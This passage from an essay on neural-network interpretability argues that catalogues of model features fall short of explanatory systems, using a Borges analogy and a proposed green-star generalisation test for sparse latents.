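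Smith compared this to a Jorge Luis Borges story about Funes, a man who remembers everything but can't think in abstractions. Funes invents a separate name for each number and doesn't see why this is the opposite of a number system. With ten digits and a rule for combining them, we can write numbers that nobody has written before, but under Funes's scheme each new number has to be learned from scratch.

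Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar complaint. They wonder whether counting and labelling all of a model's features differs much from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. They accept that sciences often begin with catalogues but object to stopping there.

A system's advantage over a list is clearest in new cases, where its explanatory power yields predictions. Gao and colleagues, for instance, explained how a sparse network counts open brackets, predicted from this that it would make mistakes on long lists, and found that it did.

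The same kind of test could help with colours and shapes. Suppose a network has seen 99 of the 100 combinations, but never a green star. A dictionary of 99 combined latents has no entry for a green star, while a dictionary of 20 separate latents already contains both "green" and "star". If the separate latents are the network's own parts, it should recognise the colour and shape of a green star about as well as those of other objects. If it fails on the green star but handles every other green object and every other star, that is evidence that the separate latents are not its own parts, however neatly they organise the other 99 cases.
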